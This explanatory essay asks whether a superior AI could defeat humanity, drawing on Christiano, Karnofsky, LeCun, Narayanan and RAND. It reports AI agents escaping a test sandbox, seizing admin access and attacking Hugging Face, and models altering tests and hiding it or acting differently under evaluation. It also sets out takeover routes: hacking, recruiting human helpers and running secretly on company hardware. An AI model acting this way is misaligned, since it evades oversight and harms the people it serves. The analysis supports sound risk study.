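# Could a technologically superior AI defeat humanity, and would competition or human coordination prevent it?

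## What it would mean for AI to defeat humanity

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems pursuing their own goals gain control of what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. For years, the people who discussed the idea were mostly specialists in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It reached the general press in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a security test and attacked another company, and after a member of OpenAI's board called the risk of a takeover high. The question here is whether AI systems could take control if they had aims opposed to ours and became far more capable than people, and what would prevent it.

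### Takeover, extinction, coups and accidents

The board member is Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human ratings and later led AI safety work for the US government. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots in the same sense that humans today call the shots". Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. By this definition, a system that has escaped from the company that built it has not taken over if a government can still switch it off.

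That definition doesn't mention death. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon after it if people could no longer keep their environment habitable. But he would also count a bloodless takeover as a disaster, because it would end human self-determination. People could survive a takeover and live in comfort with no say over their world, much like animals in a well-run reserve. Extinction could also happen without an AI takeover, for example if a human group released a laboratory-made plague. Some writers, including Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect takeover and extinction to happen together. Others use the wider term "existential risk", which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, explains as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future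 and potential of the human species. A permanent takeover could qualify even if everyone survived it.

A coup by people who use AI is a separate danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* distinguishes humans weaponizing very powerful AI from humans losing control of it. If a general replaced his soldiers and officials with obedient machines and seized the state, his subjects might be as helpless as they would be after an AI takeover, but a person would be giving the orders and the machines would be doing what he intended. The first danger can lead to the second, since a usurper might misjudge the systems that brought him to power and lose control to them.

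A serious accident also falls short of takeover. The standard example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in what should have been an isolated environment. The agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Infobae's report on Paul Christiano's lectures says the agents also obtained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test. But according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

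People recovered from that incident. Christiano's fear is that a similar one with much more capable agents could be hard to recover from, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, picks this out as a point many people probably doubt. He lists ways such an episode could end well short of catastrophe. The agents might collect their high score and lose interest in further control, for instance, or people might notice while the damage was still reversible. What separates an accident from a takeover, then, is whether people can undo it. (Christiano himself calls death in a takeover an "AI accident", meaning that nobody planned it.)

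### The vocabulary of the argument

An AI system is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with what its makers, or people generally, want. The conflict need not involve malice. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Soares gives the example of an AI system that, when a programmer asks it to fix some code, alters the tests that check the code. Users report that when they complain, the system admits the mistake, then does the same thing again and conceals it.

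*Superintelligence* means an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that proves theorems better than any living mathematician is not superintelligent if it cannot also plan a military campaign or run a laboratory better than the best people in those jobs. The definition includes groups because one model can run as many *copies*, or separate instances, at the same time. BetaKit (2026) reported Christiano's view that in four years the world could include billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

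A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power large enough to overcome all opponents together. A state that could beat any one of its neighbours but would lose to an alliance of them does not have this advantage. An AI system would probably have it if it could disable the communications of every major army in one night and keep them disabled. An AI could use such a lead to take over abruptly, but firms and governments might also hand over control to AI a little at a time.

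Whether anyone gains a decisive advantage shapes the world that follows. In a *single-AI world*, one AI system, or one group of AIs with shared goals, holds nearly all power. A million copies of one model would make a single-AI world if they had shared goals and ran the world's data centres and weapons. In a *many-AI world*, several AI systems with different goals hold power and none can overcome the rest. Christiano described something close to this in an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. In his typical future, groups of humans still compete economically and militarily, but AI systems increasingly earn the money and fight the wars on their behalf. Humans stay in charge in that version, but a many-AI world could also be one where several AIs keep one another in check and none answers to any human.

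### The argument in five premises

The case that superior AI systems could defeat humanity breaks into five claims.

1. Some AI systems come to surpass people in the abilities that win conflicts, hacking and persuasion among them.
2. Those abilities yield superior power, meaning real command over machines, money, weapons and people.
3. Using that power against people pays the systems better than trading with them.
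4. Rival AI systems do not prevent it.
5. People do not stop it in time, whether because they notice too late or because shutting the systems down proves too hard.

If all five hold and some of the systems have hostile aims, those systems take over. Their aims can be hostile without hatred, just as a builder who drains a marsh can harm the frogs simply because he wants the land.

The argument depends on all five premises, so a critic needs to refute only one, and the five together are less likely to be true than the least likely one alone. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If the same person sees a 50% chance that some of the systems have hostile aims, the result drops to about 16%. Each estimate must assume the earlier premises because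 the premises are not independent. A sudden jump in AI ability would make premise 1 true and would also make premises 2, 4 and 5 more likely, because rivals and governments would have less time to catch up. Someone who judges each premise in isolation and then multiplies will get too low a number.

Premise 3 is easy to confuse with the question of motive, or what a system wants. It concerns whether the system would lose less by using force to get what it wants than by bargaining for it. Two countries can want the same river valley and still lose less by sharing it than by fighting over it. A misaligned AI might likewise decide that a deal with people serves its goals best.

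It makes sense to judge an AI's ability and motive separately because they call for different evidence and different remedies. Tests of hacking or research skill measure ability, while motive has to be inferred from how developers train a system and how it behaves when it could gain by cheating. Stronger computer security limits what a system can do but doesn't change its goals. It is also easy to mistake reassurance about one for reassurance about the other. A system too weak to win a fight may behave well because it is benign or because misbehaving would gain it nothing, and its good behaviour alone doesn't easily show which. One reason for caution, from Christiano's lectures, is that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

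### How experts rate the danger

Experts' estimates of the risk are personal judgements rather than the output of a model. Christiano told his audience that he has no quantitative model and no comparable class of past events to count, so any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion". Hinton, who has put the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such estimates is making a wild guess, Axios reports.

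Christiano has given different figures for different questions. The lower ones come from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published on 9 September, where he writes of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The higher ones come from the first lecture, on 9 November, and from *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026) a week later.

| Where he gave it | Estimate | Period | Condition |
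|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September statement | 4% | One year | All things considered |
| Christiano, September statement | 15% | Three years | All things considered |
| Christiano, November lecture | "Something like a coin flip" | None given | Building AI as fast and in the easiest way possible |
| Patel, November interview | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | One year | None stated |
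| Patel, November interview | Significantly more than 10% | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much |

Christiano's 50% figure applies to a reckless course that he hopes the world will avoid, and he set no deadline on it in the lecture, so it should not be read as a jump from 4% in two months. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) attaches three years to the near-50% figure and cites the podcast, but the lecture does not support that reading. Comparing the two one-year figures is fairer, though even the gap between them is uncertain. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) rounds the interview remark to 10%, whereas Christiano said only that the risk was nearer to 10% than to 1%. Measured by ratios, 4% is also nearer to 10% than to 1%.

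He seems to have grown more worried. According to Infobae, he now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at around two-thirds, up from an even chance two months before, citing the many AI results in mathematics during October. He also relied on three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, who reached a similar conclusion after spending weeks at the AI company Anthropic examining private data. They could not publish that data, so outsiders cannot check it.

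Press reports differ on how soon the danger begins. In the transcript of the first lecture, he describes a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". BetaKit, covering the second lecture the following night, quotes him saying "six to 18 months". He may have used different words on different nights. In the interview with Patel, he again said six to 12 months. He expects much of the risk to fall later, and the September figures are consistent with this, since 4% in the first year and 15% over three years imply roughly 6% a year in the second and third.

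The interview also lets us roughly separate ability from the other conditions for a takeover. Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a takeover risk well above 10% on nearly the same condition. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, he must think superintelligence would lead to a takeover well over 30% of the time. That estimate combines motive and premises 2 to 5, which is a lot to judge by intuition.

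Other estimates vary widely, partly because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Axios lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is at the other end of the range of views. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in the Korean news site iNews24). He said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that because AI improves gradually across many fields, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule.

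There is little dispute that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found this. The disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. LeCun said that AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions matter because Christiano argues that machine learning research is a lot like mathematics, though messier and more dependent on scarce computing power. If AI systems can do for AI research what they did for mathematics in October, it is no longer safe to assume that progress will be gradual.

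LeCun disputes the motive as well. According to a French account, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, he holds that a drive to dominate comes from biology and does not follow from intelligence. This answers the claim that intelligent machines must crave power, but it is a weaker reply to Christiano, who worries that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that seizing resources and covering their tracks could be a way to get it. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun also blames the summer's incidents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI. A leak explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company.

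Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that such talk does harm when it dominates the debate. Someone could share this objection to how people discuss AI and still accept all five premises in plainer words.

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, is the more useful sceptic for testing the argument because he accepts so much of it. In a debate with Liron Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he said that AI may already be smarter than any individual human and that he expects it to begin improving itself within a year. Yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He also sees a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by then. These two estimates are compatible only if people who have moved into machines count as survivors. His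 main reason for rejecting doom is that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre and the market will prevent any one AI from taking control of the future. He is therefore denying premise 4. His reasoning counts against a world controlled by a single AI, but people could still lose control to many AIs even if no one system wins.

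## How AI systems could gain the upper hand with existing technology

An AI that outthinks every living person might still not gain any power, much as physicists command no troops despite being cleverer than most generals. Many accounts of an AI takeover explain how it could gain power by supposing that a superintelligence invents weapons nobody has yet imagined. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems no more capable than skilled people could defeat humanity without such inventions, if there were enough of these systems and they worked together.

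He uses "defeat" to mean that people would be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He sets motive aside and asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow them. He compares these systems to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilization and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about such a population, and therefore about AI systems in the same position. The analogy assumes that the attackers share a purpose and can use the internet freely, and a critic could challenge either assumption.

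The AI Karnofsky had in mind can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. In his second Hinton Lecture, Christiano cited a test that measures something close to this. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gives AI systems jobs of about ten hours that clients had commissioned from freelancers. The systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). An AI that still fails about three jobs in five would soon be caught if it conspired against humans. But such a steep rise in one year makes the AI Karnofsky described look much less remote than it did in 2022.

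### How many copies could run

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same computers can run a great many copies. To estimate how many, Karnofsky assumed in his notes that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second.

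A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations in a year. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations are enough to run roughly 317 million copies for one year, a figure Karnofsky rounded to 300 million. By his comparison, that is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

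The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the machines used for training could run 317 million copies at once. If it took three months, the machines must have been four times as powerful, so they could run nearly 1.3 billion.

Both inputs are guesses about a system that doesn't exist yet. Raising or lowering each one tenfold changes the result in copy-years as follows.

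| Operations to train | Copy uses 10¹³ per second | Copy uses 10¹⁴ per second | Copy uses 10¹⁵ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 317 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 317 million | 32 million |
| 10³¹ | 32 billion | 3.2 billion | 317 million |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, yet even the lowest would be a workforce larger than the US armed forces. The extremes are less likely than the middle, because a bigger model usually takes more computation both to train and to run, and the two increases partly cancel out. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. He assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computation in her central estimate, which raises his total. But he says that her central assumptions together would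 give an even higher total, since they also increase the computation needed for training.

The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is his assumption that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. He noted that a later date would only make his numbers larger, but an earlier date would make them smaller, and Christiano thinks superintelligence could come within a year. If training takes only 10²⁷ operations and a copy still uses 10¹⁴ per second, the total falls to enough computation to run about 317,000 copies for a year. That is closer to the staff of one very large company than to the population of a country, and no company has ever overthrown the world's governments.

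That smaller number is a starting point, though. A model that takes little computing power to train probably takes little to run as well, and a developer may own far more computing power than it used for one training run. Karnofsky also expected the population to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. If the first generation is small, his argument depends heavily on this growth. The growth would take time, and it would require people's cooperation for as long as people make and sell the chips. It could still be fast by Christiano's estimate, which was billions of systems within four years.

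A large group can also do less than its size suggests. A hundred million programmers would not finish a program a million times sooner than a hundred programmers, because they would spend most of their time waiting for one another. Extra workers help most when the work divides into many separate pieces, as in searching software for flaws or holding conversations with millions of people.

### Speed, copying and shared goals

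Computing power can be used to run AI copies faster as well as to run more of them. If running a copy ten times faster takes about ten times the computation per second, the computing power for Karnofsky's 317 million copies at human speed could instead run about 32 million at ten times that speed. Speed is also central to the danger Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, who can take ten mental steps for every one of ours. Together they would do as much thinking as 500 million people at ordinary speed. That is not far from Karnofsky's figure, although Amodei's geniuses are much more capable than Karnofsky's remote workers.

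If AI systems thought ten times as fast as people, they would have the equivalent of a month to prepare a response while a cabinet debated for three days. Speed helps less when a job has to wait for something outside the computer. A shipment would still take two weeks, and a cell culture would still need to grow overnight. So the advantage would be greatest in contests that people already conduct through computers, such as hacking and financial trading.

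AI systems can be copied, which would give them an advantage no army has had. An air force has to train every pilot separately and loses that training when a pilot dies, whereas a developer only has to train a model once for every copy to have the skill. If an enemy destroyed a data centre full of copies, the model could run again wherever someone had the file and suitable hardware.

But copies share weaknesses too, and a trick that fools one will probably fool them all. People could also learn about their opponent by testing an identical copy of it as often as they liked, which they can't do with human enemies. How much they would learn is uncertain. Christiano said in his third lecture that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine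 governments*).

Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies sharing goals, which he assumed from the outset. Copies of one model at least start with the same training, so fewer of them might desert than in a human conspiracy of the same size, and agents did cooperate in the Hugging Face attack. If the 317 million copies pursued separate aims, they would be rivals, and we could infer little from their number about whether they could defeat anyone.

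### Hacking

Hacking is the ability researchers have measured best. For a study published in March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built two simulated networks. One imitated a company's computers, and a complete attack on it took 32 steps. The other imitated an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs machinery, and took seven steps. The researchers had seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attack the networks without human help.

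Given the same allowance of text to read and write, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. The researchers estimated that an expert would need about six hours to get that far and around 14 hours for the whole attack. Increasing the allowance tenfold improved results by up to 59%, so someone with more computing power can get more hacking out of the same model. A month later the institute reported that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

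These networks were easier targets than real ones in one important respect, because no security team was there to stop the models and they were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also did much worse on the industrial network, where the best one in the March study completed an average of fewer than two of the seven steps. Control over physical machinery would matter more in a takeover than control over a company's email. Still, the models improved quickly over 18 months, and the Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can break into a real company.

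A break-in gives an attacker access only until the owner notices and responds. The owner can disconnect and rebuild the machines, and can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. To turn hacking into lasting power, AI systems would have to take over faster than people could recover, or stay hidden until people could no longer stop them.

### Persuasion and human helpers

An AI without a body could still act in the physical world if people acted on its behalf. Christiano said that a system working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals", Gibbs reports. The recruitment methods Karnofsky listed include deception, threats and honest offers. A system making an honest offer might tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better.

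Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), measured part of this ability. After finding that AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters did, they recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points on average. AI shifted them by 5.9 points more, give or take about 1.6 points. In a further study that asked for real donations to charity, AI raised nearly three times as much as the professionals.

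The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than agreement with a statement, because donors gave up money. But the conversations took place in writing, which removes any advantage a good canvasser gains from talking to people in person. Giving a few pounds to a good cause is also a much smaller step than betraying one's employer or country. Spies and fraudsters do persuade people to take that step, usually by finding the few who are lonely, greedy or resentful. An experiment on ordinary volunteers provides little evidence of how well AI would find and persuade such people.

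An AI would not need to persuade most people. If it approached ten million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have 1,000 helpers, more than many successful coups have begun with. But any of the 9,999,000 who refused could go to the police, so a careful system would have to approach far fewer people or hide what it was asking for. Hiding it may be easier than it sounds, since someone who rents an office or signs for a delivery seldom needs to know who the customer is.

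### Money, robots and somewhere safe to run

Money would help an AI with nearly everything else. Karnofsky suggested that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a software engineer or a financial trader, and that a large enough population could build a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. The copies would earn less in total than those salaries suggest, because a hundred million new traders would compete away one another's profits and a hundred million new engineers would push down the price of software. An AI could use its wealth to prepare for a takeover, but it could not count on its bank balance once the conflict was in the open, because people could stop honouring the account and a government that discovered who owned it could freeze it.

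Much of the world's computing power sits in a limited number of places, which people could shut down or attack if it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity. Karnofsky therefore thought that the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run safely, do research and build equipment. It might legally belong to human allies, or AIs might run secretly on a company's own machines while appearing to do the company's work. In time the headquarters might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

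Karnofsky described two ways this could happen. In one, people use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and the systems behave well for years, much as would-be revolutionaries mostly avoid attacks on the government that would fail. In the other, people run human-level AI on only a small fraction of the available computers. Karnofsky thought this could in many ways be even more dangerous. The researcher Carl Shulman calls the unused computers "dry tinder", because a single escaped system could copy itself onto them and meet little competition. That risk depends on how easily an unknown customer can rent powerful computers without the owner asking questions, which data centre companies and governments could change.

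With robots and drones, an AI would need fewer people to do physical work for it. Christiano expects that increasingly powerful AI could commandeer robots and other real-world infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Amodei pointed to existing machines that an AI could take over, such as self-driving cars. He also doubted whether AI needs a body to exert control, since people already do a lot for others they have never met. But captured machines can only do what they were built to do, so hijacked cars could block every road in a city but could not replace a burnt-out transformer.

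### Power stations and chip factories

That transformer raises the obvious objection that AI systems depend on people for everything physical. They run on electricity from power stations that people operate and on chips from factories that rely on thousands of human suppliers. Backup generators at a data centre typically have fuel for days rather than months. If the power station's workers walked out, the copies would stop once that fuel ran out, however many there were and however fast they thought.

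Karnofsky agreed that running on servers would make life harder for hostile AIs, but he did not find this very reassuring. People can shut the AIs down only if they know that they need to and which machines to turn off. They also have to be willing to lose whatever else runs on those machines, which by then might include hospital and banking systems. Gibbs reports that, according to Christiano, if a government took drastic action to shut AI down, AI systems could spread so much confusion that an ordinary person could not tell whether the culprit was AI, the government or a technology company.

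Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. A dictator and his secret police cannot run a power station by themselves, so he relies on engineers, who go to work because they want their wages and fear the consequences of refusing. An AI that controlled money and weapons could rely on engineers for the same reasons. To use their leverage, people would need to be able to stop work together. Dictators work hard to prevent this, and an AI could too. But a general strike that cut off electricity would threaten an AI more than a dictator, who can survive a week without it, because the AI needs electricity to run.

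Because AI systems depend on people for physical work, suddenly exterminating humanity looks self-defeating for any AI that wants to keep running, at least until robots can mine, manufacture and make repairs without people. This dependence does less to rule out a takeover in which most people stay alive and maintain the infrastructure. It also gives hostile systems a reason to wait and behave well while people build those robots. How long they would have to wait depends partly on technologies that don't exist yet.

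### People with good tools

Another objection is that people would have AI as well. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist (not the commentator Prakash Narayanan), and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make this objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that comparing an AI with an unaided human brain ignores the tools that make people powerful. A person with a telescope sees further than any animal, and people have used tools to extend their control over the world throughout history. In their view, safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and intelligence provides only part of that power. People can let AI become more intelligent while restricting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to cut it off.

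Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there are many real-world tasks in which human limits are severe enough for AI to far outperform trained people. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation study is some evidence against the second prediction, since AI beat professional fundraisers at getting people to donate. It doesn't refute the prediction, because people who give to charity may be glad they did. But the size of the gap counts against the broader claim that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level.

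Another reply is that the AI systems people use for defense might not be trustworthy. A security team that defends a network with a trustworthy AI has a good chance against a hostile one, but if the team relies on a copy of the model that is attacking it, that copy could help the attacker. Karnofsky thought the danger was greatest when most of the AIs that people turned to for help were coordinating against them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest when AI systems are varied and at least some of them are reliable. An older, weaker model that people understand well might be more useful in that situation than the newest one.

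For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but programs improved until the person had nothing to add. War and politics are far messier than chess, so people might stay useful in them for much longer. But when decisions must be made within seconds, a team of people and AI that waits for a person to approve every move will lose to one that doesn't. The need for speed would also push defenders to give their own AI more freedom, which would weaken the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on.

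In a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Christiano thinks a sustained acceleration is likely, so they disagree mostly about whether the discontinuity will happen. They may also disagree about how much real-world practice an AI would need. In Patel's interview, Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of matching. Nobody has built such a system, and success in mathematics, where a computer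 can check the answer, is weak evidence that an AI could run a war successfully.

### Why killing everyone is hard

The most reassuring research concerns extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US military, considered three ways AI might wipe out humanity: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They could not rule out extinction, but concluded that it would be extremely hard to cause in each case because people are numerous, adaptable and live almost everywhere. A plague that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 survivors.

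Vermeer and his colleagues also concluded that an AI could succeed only if it had extinction as a goal, controlled important physical systems through computers, persuaded or deceived people into helping while it avoided detection, and kept operating after the people who maintained it were gone. The AI researcher Gary Marcus is similarly sceptical. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report, he thinks AI could worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out.

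A takeover might be easier than extinction, since it could leave everyone alive. Two of RAND's four requirements for extinction would then not apply, because the systems would not need extinction as a goal and could keep their human maintainers. They would still need to control physical systems and be able to deceive or persuade people, and the hacking and persuasion studies suggest that AI is improving at the skills behind both.

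People live almost everywhere, which makes humanity hard to wipe out and might also help it resist, because people so spread out are hard to police. Occupying armies have often needed far more soldiers to hold a country than to defeat its army. But a government can stay in power while a few thousand rebels survive in the mountains, as long as they can't stop it from governing. Similarly, an AI that held the power grid, the communications networks and most of the weapons could remain in charge while many people lived free in remote places, provided that none of them could reach anything it needed.

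## How much undiscovered technology could add

New technology might let AI systems stop depending on people for chips and electricity. It might also give them weapons that nobody had prepared a defence against.

The argument that such technology is waiting to be found is that the laws of physics allow far more kinds of machine than people have built. Living cells prove that some of these machines can be tiny and copy themselves. An inventor who thought faster and better than people would probably invent them first. If nobody else had anything comparable, that inventor would have a decisive strategic advantage.

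This treats three separate claims as one: that a technology is possible, that an AI could find it mostly by thinking, and that the AI could build enough of it before others noticed or caught up. The history of the atomic bomb shows that the first does not guarantee the other two. By 1939 physicists knew that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, but the United States did not have a bomb until 1945. Most of the effort went into huge factories for producing uranium and plutonium, which calculation could not replace. Soviet spies learned of the project while it was under way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

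### Living cells as proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They make their case about future technology most fully in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's website. Their main example is algae, which they describe as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Like all cells, algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and join amino acids in the specified order to make proteins. The same ribosome can make an enormous variety of proteins, some of which make other materials, such as bone. Microscopic, self-copying, programmable factories are therefore physically possible.

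Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a good engineer could do much better than cells. Evolution proceeds by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself. Suppose a device needs five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. The chance that one individual has all five is one in 100,000, so natural selection can almost never favour the complete device. An engineer can put the five parts together directly. Proteins also hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond, which leaves room for stronger materials. People have already outdone nature in some respects. For example, aircraft carry loads about 10,000 times heavier than any bird can.

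In an earlier post, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes "diamondoid bacteria", machines that copy themselves using solar power. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an online essay, notes that he offered this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do. On the book's website, he and Soares are more careful. They call it their "best guess" that a superintelligence could work out this kind of engineering, and say that the takeover described in their book doesn't need it. They also distinguish designing something from making it. In 1998 Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, designed an artificial red blood cell that would, by his calculations, deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Nobody knows how to make one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might never work.

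### Drexler and Smalley on molecular factories

Much of this thinking comes from K. Eric Drexler, who popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s. He proposed molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by bringing molecules together at precise points. *Nanosystems* (1992) contains his supporting calculations. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such machines could not work, and the two argued about it in letters printed in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

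Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine placing atoms one by one would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. He argued that the fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they moved. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that his machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

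Smalley responded to that comparison by arguing that the enzymes we know work in water, so they can't build anything that is chemically unstable in water. He wrote that life can make wood, flesh and bone, but not steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that people had failed to find for centuries, and Smalley asked him to describe it.

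Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors would carry molecules to mechanical arms, which would press them together. By controlling which molecules met, the machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. He expected engineers to start with simple molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, then use those to build more precise ones.

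Smalley still objected. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but most of the time it will be the wrong one. To get the right one, many surrounding atoms have to guide the molecules as they react, which again calls for something like an enzyme. He believed Drexler's machines could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions.

Smalley went too far in 2001 when he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out, his objections apply to building with mechanically positioned molecules, not to self-replication itself. But his doubt about the range of usable reactions remains serious. Drexler answered it with theoretical arguments, and nobody has since built the kind of factory he described.

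Smalley's examples also matter for an AI takeover, because an AI needs silicon and copper to keep running. If he was right, an AI might design new organisms, but they couldn't replace a chip factory or a power cable. The AI would still depend on people, or on robots of ordinary size.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Even if molecular factories are possible, someone has to discover how to build them. Amodei allows that even a very fast AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a shopping trip that takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes instead of three hours, which is only two and a half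 times faster.

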